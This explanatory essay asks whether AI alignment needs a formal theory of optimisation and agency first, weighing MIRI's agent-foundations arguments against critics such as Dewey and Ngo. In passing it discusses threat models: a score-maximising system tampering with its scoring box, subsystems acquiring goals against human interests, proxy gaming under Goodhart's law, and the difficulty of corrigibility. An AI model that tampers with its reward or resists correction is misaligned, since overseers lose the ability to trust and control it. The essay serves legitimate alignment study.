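# Does AI Alignment Need a Formal Theory of Optimisation First? Decision Theory, Bounded Rationality and the Case Against Waiting

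## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Researchers disagree about how much theory this work needs. Some think nobody can reliably align a powerful AI system until people understand optimisation, agency and reasoning with limited resources much better than they do now. Others think alignment work should go ahead on existing systems, because researchers can discover which concepts are missing only by working on concrete problems.

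In this dispute, *optimisation* means a process that pushes the world, or a quantity, towards a small set of preferred outcomes from many starting points. It doesn't require a mind. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. The resulting design met the criterion by using circuit-board tracks as a makeshift radio and amplifying oscillating signals from nearby computers, although a radio was not part of the task.

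An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is well explained as choosing actions for their expected consequences. Philosophers usually have a person in mind, but alignment researchers use the word more widely, so a chess program can count as one. How well the word fits any given trained network is an open question.

*Decision theory* is the study of which action an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the normative branch as the study of what criteria an agent's preferences should satisfy, leaving aside which desires are worth having. An agent with terrible goals can therefore satisfy those criteria. *Utility* is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome. It need not measure money or pleasure, and the agent's preferences need not be selfish.

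### One choice, with numbers

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o), where U(o) is the utility of outcome o, Pₐ(o) is the probability of o supposing the agent chooses action a, and the sum is over all possible outcomes.

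The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the rule to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

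She should take the umbrella. The numbers in the cells can be derived from an agent's preferences between gambles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944. The 5 means that the walker would be equally happy to carry the umbrella or to toss a fair coin between getting wet and walking dry with her hands free. She should therefore leave the umbrella at home if the chance of rain is below one half.

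Ranking the outcomes does not settle the choice. If the three utilities are 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry, the ranking stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. So the walker also has to know how much better one outcome is than another. Anyone who writes a utility function for a machine commits to these differences too, whether or not they thought about them.

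### What the calculation assumes

The sum is easy because the set-up has already removed most of what makes real choices hard. Four assumptions do this.

One is that the table is complete, meaning that every possibility falls under exactly one act, one state of the weather and one outcome. But the walker could also postpone the walk, and the wind could break the umbrella. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave the theory one of its standard forms, restricted it to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains his distinction using his own two proverbs. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, while in a large world there are bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them.

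Decision theorists have begun to work on the larger kind. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) raise the puzzle that agents cannot control which possibilities they fail to think of, yet seem to learn in which situations surprises are likely. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If the walker had thought only of rain and sunshine, at 0.6 and 0.4, and then gave snow a chance of 0.1, rain would drop to 0.54 and sunshine to 0.36. Steele and Stefánsson, among others, reject this principle, which also does not settle how much probability the new possibility should get.

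The calculation also assumes that, given the weather, each act leads to one definite, known outcome. But if someone turns down a bet on a coin and nobody tosses it, there is no fact about what she would have won. Several philosophers address this by replacing the definite outcome with the chances of each possible outcome, which works as long as someone can supply those chances.

The theory also ignores the cost of computation. This hardly matters for four multiplications, but in general the theory treats an agent as knowing everything that follows logically from what it already knows, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Savage on one consequence. To comply with the theory, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage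 asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

*Bounded rationality* is reasoning and choosing well with limited time, memory and information. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who in 1955 set out to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. It now covers both psychological studies of rules of thumb and formal models of agents whose thinking uses up their limited resources.

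The remaining assumption is that the agent stands outside the world it models. The weather does not depend on whether the walker packs an umbrella, or on a forecast of her decision. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick used in 1969 against one version of expected utility theory, drops this assumption. A predictor offers a closed box, which holds either $1 million or nothing, and an open box with $1,000. The chooser may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already guessed the choice, and she put the million in only if she expected the chooser to leave the open box. Suppose that her guess is right nine times in ten, whatever the choice is, and count each dollar as one unit of utility.

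Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that one has made a particular choice. Taking only the closed box then scores 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both boxes scores 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Causal decision theory holds the contents of the closed box fixed because the choice can no longer affect them, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the probability that the million is there. The two theories agree about the umbrella but disagree here because the environment contains a forecast of the agent. A program is in much the same position if other people can copy it or read its code.

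A *gap* is a case where the standard theory gives a bad answer, or none, because one of these assumptions fails. For the digit of π, the bad answer is to compute it, however much work that takes. The theory gives no answer for an outcome missing from the table, and Newcomb's problem has two answers, with no agreement on which is right. This doesn't show that a gap in the theory will cause a fault in a machine, since people make sensible decisions about carrying umbrellas without computing anything.

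### Where the research programme came from

Work on such gaps for the sake of alignment is called *agent foundations*. Much of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This covers fewer systems than the definition above and requires more of their goals. They divide the task into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

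Most of the agenda is about making agents pursue a goal reliably, which Soares and Fallenstein call *highly reliable agent design* and divide into four topics. Realistic world-models concern how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Decision theory is included because nobody has a satisfactory general account of *counterfactuals*, claims about what would happen if an agent took an action that it may not take. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out, like the digit of π. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. The rest of the agenda covers designs that tolerate human error and ways for a system to learn what people value.

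Soares and Fallenstein offered this as a partial list of what alignment needs. They chose problems that few others were studying, that bore specifically on alignment, that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system, and on which they thought immediate progress was possible. They call program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial, but they left it out mainly because many researchers were already working on it.

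Five years later Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, also from MIRI, rearranged the same problems around one contrast. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and which action she takes is just another fact about it. The researchers feel that they understand Alexei. For him, optimisation is a matter of taking a function from actions to rewards and returning the action with the highest reward. Emmy has no such function to work with, and their open problems are all about her:

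- *Decision theory*: how can an agent compare actions when it is part of the environment and will in fact take only one of them?
- *Embedded world-models*: how can an agent model a world larger than itself, when the true description of that world is too big to be among its hypotheses?
- *Robust delegation*: how can an agent build a successor more intelligent than itself and have good reason to trust it with the original goals?
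- *Subsystem alignment*: how can an agent keep its own parts from working against it, including optimisers that its searches create by accident?

These areas overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant themselves stress, and they regard them as parts of one puzzle.

### What "theory" means, and what people claim for it

This debate is difficult partly because people use "formal theory" for results of very different strength. The weakest is a clear concept, where people can say what they are after and recognise examples but cannot yet write it down exactly. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or cause them, was at this stage in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein had the concept but reported that nobody had managed to formalise it.

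Defining an agent precisely is a further step, and even a precisely defined agent may be impossible to build. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an exactly specified agent that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward across all computable environments. It is a mathematical version of Alexei, but no computer can run it.

A designer can directly use a theorem whose conditions she can check and whose conclusion describes how the system will behave. I. J. Good proved one in 1967. He showed that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rule of probability theory never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence that may bear on its decision. A designer whose system met those conditions would know in advance that it had no reason to turn down free information. But a real machine spends time and memory on reading evidence, so it never quite meets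 the condition that the evidence is free.

Soares and Fallenstein ask for a "formal understanding" of exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why this particular system should be expected to solve it. They write that only the problem statement can be worked on before practical smarter-than-human systems exist. In the terms used above, their agenda mostly seeks definitions, in the hope that usable guarantees will follow.

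People also confuse three claims about what such theory is for. The mildest is that it would help. Much of the agenda's wording supports only this claim, such as the statement that its research would make aligned systems "easier" to develop.

A much stronger claim is that powerful AI cannot be aligned without the theory. Soares and Fallenstein come close to this claim, but they call it unlikely, rather than impossible, that anyone could align a superintelligent system built from poorly understood rules of thumb. They hold that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can kill people. They add that not every part of the problem needs solving in advance, since early systems might do some of the work if people could trust them enough. Demski and Garrabrant are more guarded. They worry that developers may build powerful optimisers with "the wrong basic concepts", and they doubt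 that ordinary progress in AI will correct those concepts. But they decline to argue at any length that AI needs these particular insights, and they praise alignment research that aims at more direct applications.

The claim that something should wait could mean that alignment researchers should hold off on applied work until the theory exists, or that companies should hold off on building more powerful AI. Someone could support one without the other, for example by wanting the companies to stop and the applied researchers to carry on. Neither MIRI text asks for either kind of waiting. Soares and Fallenstein want theory to arrive before smarter-than-human systems do, and they propose starting the research early to achieve this.

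One can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. Even if theory is indispensable, researchers may find it through experiments on existing systems, and if developers press on regardless, an imperfect method may be better than none. The claims also require different evidence. A single theorem that improved a real system would show that theory can help, but aligning one powerful system without theory would refute the claim that it is indispensable. Whether to wait depends mainly on how long the theory would take and what other people would build in the meantime, which no theorem can settle.

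## The argument that theory must come first

Supporters of this argument give different reasons in different places, and nobody has written a version that all of them accept. Most versions rely on something like these five premises:

1. Some mistakes with a powerful AI system would be irreversible, so its designers can't rely on testing alone.
2. The designers therefore need to understand why the system works.
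3. Nobody has that understanding yet, even in principle.
4. A mathematical theory of agents would supply it.
5. Nothing else is likely to supply it in time.

The word "must" depends on the last premise, because the first four support only the claim that the theory would help.

### Why testing may not be enough

Nate Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, returns to Bird and Layzell's accidental radio. He imagines that they had wanted an oscillator that worked on any circuit board, and had tested their designs on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant. They wouldn't have thought to simulate circuit tracks carrying radio signals, so the tests could not have revealed that a design depended on those signals. Soares expects this problem to get much worse when the search process is smarter than a human. He still calls extensive testing essential, but he also wants the designers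 to know why the search should produce only satisfactory solutions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) adds a deadline to the argument. Scientists can usually retry as often as they like, but Yudkowsky thinks people are not on course to solve the problems he describes in time "on the first critical try", meaning the first occasion when failure would be fatal. He explicitly does not claim that these problems are impossible in principle.

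Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's post, asked why people couldn't test for safety long before a system is superintelligent, for instance on a hundred childlike AIs, and then scale up the safest designs. Such tests would catch any fault that weak systems already show, but not those that appear only once a system is capable enough to find the bad solution, and nobody knows how many faults are like that. It's therefore reasonable to doubt that testing is enough, but designers could also respond by monitoring a system or restricting what it can do, and neither requires a full account of how it reasons.

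Soares's own comparison supports a fairly modest need for understanding. He thinks neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory. But they would not have known to check whether a system gives some possibility a prior probability of zero. Such a system can never learn that the possibility is true, because the standard rule for updating beliefs multiplies the prior by a number, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Soares expects that without such tools researchers would have had "a harder time" designing highly reliable algorithms, which is a much weaker claim than that they would have failed.

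### The program nobody could write

Soares looks for what is missing by asking which problems would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. He imagines a computer the size of Jupiter that runs Python and has access to the internet and some robotic factories and laboratories. He then asks how one would write a program for it that makes the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The program may take apart anything to get the carbon.

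For other problems, we know a procedure that would work given unlimited computing power. Soares imagines an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A huge computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict its observations, give simpler ones more weight, and choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. This procedure is a bounded version of AIXI.

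The procedure uses only the score each hypothesis predicts, not the hypothesis's internal structure. This is also why the box has to be indestructible, since the highest-scoring plan for a breakable box is very likely to involve opening it and tampering with the score.

Real diamonds don't come with a score, so the diamond program has to do three things:

1. Build a model of the world from what its sensors report.
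2. Predict what would happen under each plan it could carry out.
3. Measure how much diamond each predicted future contains, and carry out the plan with the most.

The first problem is the measuring function, which has to take a predicted world and return the amount of diamond in it. The hypotheses in the brute-force method are arbitrary programs that have only their output format in common, a stream of sensor readings. Two of them could predict the same readings but store the carbon atoms in completely different ways, or not represent atoms at all, so the programmer can't specify which part of a hypothesis the function should measure.

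Suppose she avoids this by requiring models made of atoms and bonds. The machine then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its best model no longer has an entry for "carbon atom", so the function that counted carbon atoms stops working. Soares wants a method that builds models at several levels and keeps the goal connected to them as the levels change, but he says nobody knows how to write even a slow one. He adds that prediction and ranking are unsolved too.

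A programmer could avoid this by giving a person a button to press whenever the machine seems to be making diamonds, and telling the machine to maximise button presses. The problem then has a score again, but the score depends on the judgement of someone less intelligent than the machine, and Soares doubts that maximising it will always produce correct behaviour.

He concludes that anyone who can't say how to write a program for a Jupiter-sized computer probably isn't ready to design a practical version. He cites Claude Shannon's account of perfect chess play, which came decades before a machine beat the world champion.

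Several commenters thought the unlimited computer was the problem. Cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where people build systems out of many approximations and judge them by experiment. Another commenter argued that the puzzle about carbon atoms arises only for a machine with one true model of the world. A reasoner with limited resources would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them. Its designers would still have to match "carbon atom" in one model to the right arrangement of particles in another. The commenter thought experimental machine learning was best suited to solving that problem, and that AI researchers would have to solve it anyway.

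Soares replied that people could have made the same defence of the expert systems of the 1970s, with their piles of special rules. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of those rules with one method. Cannell answered that the rules survived for decades in most applications. Soares strongly expected that a programmer from the future could explain the algorithm for building models at several levels. He also considered that the programmer might say it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

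That is close to how companies build their leading systems in 2026. Language models can discuss diamond in terms of gemstones, bonds or electrons, and nobody first worked out how to write such a program for a Jupiter-sized computer. So Soares's test of readiness was wrong about what people could build. It has held up better as a claim about giving those systems a chosen goal, because nobody has shown how to make the real amount of diamond such a network's goal and then verify that it is. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might be able to design general AI before they understood reliable reasoning well enough to align it.

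### Taylor's five steps

Jessica Taylor wrote a more careful version of this argument, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes as giving the key motivations for its research on highly reliable agent design. She distinguishes *top-level reasoning*, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from *subsystem reasoning*, which the top level produces and which the designers by default do not understand as an algorithm.

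AlphaGo's designers at DeepMind understand the tree search that the Go program uses to look ahead through possible moves, the games it plays against itself, and the procedure that adjusts its networks. They don't understand how its policy network suggests a move, a process that may include some prediction of consequences.

Taylor's argument also uses two other terms. *Consequentialist reasoning* is choosing actions by predicting their results, and a *pivotal act* is one large enough to change humanity's long-run prospects. The steps are:

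1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI development follows its default path, that reasoning won't be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in a subsystem.
4. Reasoning that arises in a subsystem will probably come with what is in some sense a random goal, and this goal won't match human interests.
5. The default path therefore leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

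One objection to the first step is that people could do the planning and use limited AI systems as tools. Taylor worries that this would take a lot of human labour, and that people would plan less well than a superintelligent system.

The claim about the default path looks stronger than it did in 2017. Taylor could then hope that future systems would resemble AlphaGo, whose performance she thought tree search and self-play mostly explained. The designers of a language model understand the training procedure, but much of whatever planning the model does happens inside its learned weights. (Some of it now appears as text that people can read, which doesn't fit neatly into either of her categories.)

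The assumption of a random goal is the weakest step in the argument. Training selects networks that score well, so their goals, if they have any, are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Taylor's conclusion depends on how far a goal that scored well in training departs from the intended one in other situations. Her phrase "in some sense" allows for goals that are not strictly random, but she does not estimate the size of this gap.

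Even someone who accepts every step of the argument doesn't have to work on agent foundations. Taylor lists other responses, including Paul Christiano's programme of aligning a "messy" system whose good reasoning does happen in a subsystem. MIRI's approach was to find a simple core of good reasoning and get people to build AI around it. They would still have to direct that reasoning at the right objective.

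The argument also doesn't show that this core lies in MIRI's particular topics. Taylor writes that nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and related topics were the right place to look. One could instead study good reasoning by, for example, thinking about how to train systems that plan with a learned model. She attributes MIRI's focus mostly to intuitions that are hard to argue for explicitly.

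Soares replied to her that he did not think people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system. He would be noticeably less worried if they did have to understand it first.

### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky tried to convey the intuition in a 2018 dialogue, set in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus and no theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon at launch won't arrive there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can steer on the way.

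Beth's colleagues are trying to find the speed and angle at which an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, would fire a ball that keeps circling for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it's alarming that nobody can solve it. Her institute is also trying to work out how to get from a changing acceleration to a position, which is integration. This problem corresponds to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, whose connection to a finished AI system is just as hard to see.

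In the dialogue, Beth thinks that if a theorem shows that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might add steering jets and get a real rocket there. She thinks this would raise the chance of success from roughly zero to something more than zero. She doesn't expect a proof to make anyone certain where a rocket will land, though theorists are often misread as wanting that.

Yudkowsky chose a world in which Beth is right. The essay's defenders accept this, and say that it only describes where he thinks the understanding of alignment stands. It gives readers another hypothesis about the state of the field, which they then have to check against evidence. In a different world, Alfonso's wish to steer as he goes might be sensible.

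The history of spaceflight also supports the case for theory less than the story suggests. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, and that engineers had many other problems to solve.

### Concepts that survive optimisation

John Wentworth, an independent-minded ally of MIRI's approach, offers an argument rather than an analogy like the rocket story. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022), he starts with a plan he calls stupid, in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. This can fail because people label some bad things as good. Even with perfect labels, it can fail if the system learns a goal that matches them in training but not elsewhere.

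Both failures are mild until something optimises hard. This is *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a proxy stops being a good one once people or machines optimise for it. Wentworth illustrates it with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity and huge, useless ones when they rewarded weight.

He denies that every proxy must fail. But suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, and their proxy for this is zero correlation between the signal and the secret. An adversary can still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. For example, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio leaks Y = X². X and XY both average 0, so the correlation between X and Y is zero, but anyone who measures Y knows whether the secret is 0.

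The right quantity is the *mutual information*,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

which is zero only if the two signals are statistically independent. In the small case it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in the secret. If the engineers get it down to zero, no analysis of the radio signal alone will reveal anything, however clever the adversary is. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up like this a "True Name", and he thinks alignment needs True Names for concepts such as human values, goals and optimisation.

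This sounds like a demand for exactness. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with anything, and that no finite sample could confirm it. Wentworth replied that approximations are fine so long as they generalise. Suppose a proxy V never differs from the true utility U by more than ε. If a is the best action according to V, and b is the best according to U, then

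U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

So optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε, however hard one optimises. But if V is accurate only for familiar actions, V(a) can exceed U(a) by any amount when a is unfamiliar, and the first inequality fails.

Wentworth's argument therefore supports only the claim that designers need a proxy that is good in every state the optimiser can reach. They could get one by finding the right concept or by limiting which states the optimiser can reach, and his argument gives no reason to prefer finding the concept.

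A correct definition can also fail in use. Suppose a random bit controls a device's power consumption, and its radio emits a 1 whenever that bit differs from a secret bit. The radio signal alone has zero mutual information with the secret bit, but someone who also reads the electricity meter can recover the secret exactly. Engineers who checked only the radio would have used the right formula but left out the power consumption, much as a simulation of a circuit board leaves out radio waves.

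Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without the mathematics. Markets and reputation solved the nail problem long before anyone had a robust theory of either, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously, and that without the right concept they would not notice a failure in time. This argument supports looking for the concepts, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, because he leaves his evidence that luck is unlikely for another essay.

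He does explain how a question about values turns into one about agents, a step Taylor had left to intuition. Suppose Alice wants an apple. One might state this precisely by giving her a utility function. Its inputs are variables in her model of the world, so one has to define a world-model and then explain what makes a variable in it refer to a real apple, which is the diamond problem again.

### Which justifications imply necessity

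*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts arguments from papers, forum posts and conversations with researchers into four justifications.

| Justification | What the research has to deliver | Does it imply that theory is necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Better understanding of some topics relevant to safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency, even without a precise theory | Yes |
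| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any agent will behave, including networks nobody understands | Yes |

They treat precise specification and prediction as special cases of deconfusion. Prediction is much more demanding than precise specification because it has to work for whatever system people build.

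Rice and Manheim attribute the deconfusion argument to several people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski. Demski also expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. No MIRI researcher seems to have argued for prediction, although some critics write as if one had. Wentworth does pursue prediction. Wei Dai has made the modest case, that decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures might make an AI unsafe.

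The three stronger justifications give much more support to the claim that theory would help than to the claim that it is indispensable. Demski, for instance, has said that safety work seems "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused". This is his impression, and others can see the same confusion and expect to manage despite it.

In their summary, Rice and Manheim count the agenda as promising if AI safety matters, if research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed, and if a theory of at least one of the three stronger sorts can be found and would help. Because the theory only has to help, the case for making it a priority depends on the prediction that machine learning safety research is unlikely to succeed. A theorem about ideal agents is no evidence for that prediction.

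Critics dispute both parts of this argument. Rohin Shah doubts that theories of rationality will ever be precise enough to support long chains of inference about real systems, and Daniel Dewey doubts that they would apply in practice. Richard Ngo argues that machine learning research also makes people less confused about minds and agency. If he is right, alignment could need deconfusion without needing agent foundations.

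MIRI's best-known authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, have since focused mostly on the failure of current methods. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want people to stop building it.

### Mathematics without experiments

If theory has to come first, researchers must be able to develop it before the systems it describes exist. Alex Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that they can. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks creating one to study would be far too dangerous. He also doesn't think current AI models display the phenomenon he wants to understand.

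Altair also thinks he already has enough data, because the builders of AI systems know the laws behind them, which are the mathematics of computation and the details of the learning algorithms. A chemist, by contrast, needs experiments to tell which of many possible laws matter obeys. Altair wants to know what follows from the laws behind AI systems, such as what fraction of systems will seek similar means, like resources, whatever their final goals. He compares this to the theory of computation, which people developed before they had computers. He limits this argument to agent foundations, and thinks other safety researchers can usefully experiment on existing models.

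The longest reply came from a commenter who doubted this. The commenter argued that humans are generally intelligent and sometimes act like agents, that anyone can run cheap experiments on current AI models, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either is hard to trust about the first powerful systems. The commenter added that people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. A defender answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that information theory and much of Einstein's work began with someone thinking hard.

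The comparison with computing also fails because nobody builds a trained network to match a definition of an agent. Engineers build a computer to match the mathematical definition, so the theorems apply to it if the engineers have done their job. With a trained network, someone has to measure whether it meets the theorem's conditions. Altair's method could therefore be enough for people who intend to build an agent from the ground up, but it can't be enough for those who want to predict the behaviour of networks trained by other means.

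His replies to the commenters are more moderate than the essay. He says he did not mean that his work needs no contact with reality, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that experiments on current models would not help him. One commenter had already made a similar prediction, that language models would do reasonably well, without further training, at approximating an idealised predictor that considers every possible program and favours simple ones. They apparently do, although the commenter called the evidence very loose.

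Altair has nothing to test yet. He had been working on the problem for a little over three years when he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more.

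## The argument against waiting for theory

Critics of the theory-first argument usually accept its starting point, that some mistakes with powerful AI could be irreversible and that nobody yet understands such systems well enough to be confident in them. They doubt the later steps, for several reasons. A finished theory might not describe the systems people actually build, or there might be no neat theory to find. The complaint that "we are confused about agency" might be too broad to guide research. And researchers may have to get stuck on a concrete problem before they can tell which concepts they need.

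### Would the theory fit the systems?

Daniel Dewey reviewed MIRI's research in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, he asks how much highly reliable agent design would help if it reached "a high level of maturity". His main estimates therefore assume that the researchers achieve their research goals.

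| Question | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| Will the research apply to early advanced AI systems? | about 25% |
| Would it significantly help people build aligned systems, if they did little other alignment research? | about 20% |
| Would it significantly help, given a reasonable amount of other alignment research? | about 10% |

If a theory has to apply in order to help, the first two figures imply that Dewey gives an applicable theory about a 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% chance of helping significantly. So he mainly doubts that the theory would fit. (He put a question mark after the 25%, so this division is only a rough guide.)

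He describes MIRI's method as a "complete axiomatic approach" because it aims for axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning. He couldn't find a case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest existing work was AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor behind it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thinks this is a much weaker benefit than MIRI was claiming.

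Dewey also worries that a practical system, which could only approximate the axioms, might lose the properties that made them attractive. Even an accurate description could be useless. For example, a neural network that predicts its next input could perhaps be described as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but this might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

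His other evidence is that few AI researchers were enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but after the reviews Open Philanthropy thought the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considers whether researchers were unenthusiastic because of MIRI's distance from academia. He thinks philosophers have overlooked a significant advance in MIRI's decision theory for a similar reason. But he trusted his advisers' technical judgement, and other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility, had attracted prominent supporters.

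Richard Ngo has since criticised Open Philanthropy for deferring to the taste of researchers who didn't yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. His criticism of the survey is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing precedents.

Dewey lowers his estimate from 20% to 10% because he thinks it is more promising to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with them in unfamiliar situations. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorse. He borrows an argument from Paul Christiano that the imitation needn't be perfect, since a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would object to being killed. Dewey calls his arguments here "pretty loose".

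Soares replied in the comments that he didn't expect an advanced system to need bug-free or provably safe code. He worried about early design decisions that look small and are hard to undo, like the choice in the early 1970s to end text strings in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing their length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combines ideas that the field was already using. He saw a better precedent in how machine learning researchers use Bayesian probability to justify their methods, and he expected a good model of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

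This is a good answer to the claim that theory never helps, but it concedes much of the case against waiting. Researchers can use a Bayesian justification for one component without a complete description of the system, and they can start building before they finish the mathematics.

Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had looked for faults in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code. He added that Solomonoff induction has reliability problems similar to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve such problems too.

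Since 2017, events have mostly favoured Dewey on fit. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of the time, but companies have gone on building large trained networks. Events have been less favourable to the other half of his case, that training on human judgement would leave little for theory to do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

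Dewey still thought the theorists should continue, because few other people would do the research if MIRI didn't. A 10% chance that it would help significantly made him "excited to support at least some" of it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

### Is there a neat theory to find?

Dewey's doubts concern a theory that people have already worked out. In 2018 Ngo questioned whether anyone could work one out, because he thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations and prove things about it. Nothing in biology makes sense without fitness, but biologists can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

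His main evidence was that human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of them so far. He anticipated the objection that humans can reason about many things they didn't evolve to deal with, which suggests some simple general ability. He answered that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and this doesn't make its fitness easy to formalise. He said he was explaining his position more than justifying it. He later thought the core disagreement was about how much we can learn about the systems people are worried about by studying arbitrarily intelligent agents, as theorists do.

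Ngo says he has since changed his position "dramatically", and he now endorses something very close to the view he was criticising. He took up agent foundations around 2024. A subject that nobody understands yet looks messy whether or not it is. Ngo asks, for example, whether people before Newton would have thought physics too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma, and whether people before Darwin would have said the same about life.

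This is a good reason not to treat apparent messiness as strong evidence. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and Ngo accepts that some fields have stayed messy. His change of mind does show that someone who knew the sceptical case well could stop believing it.

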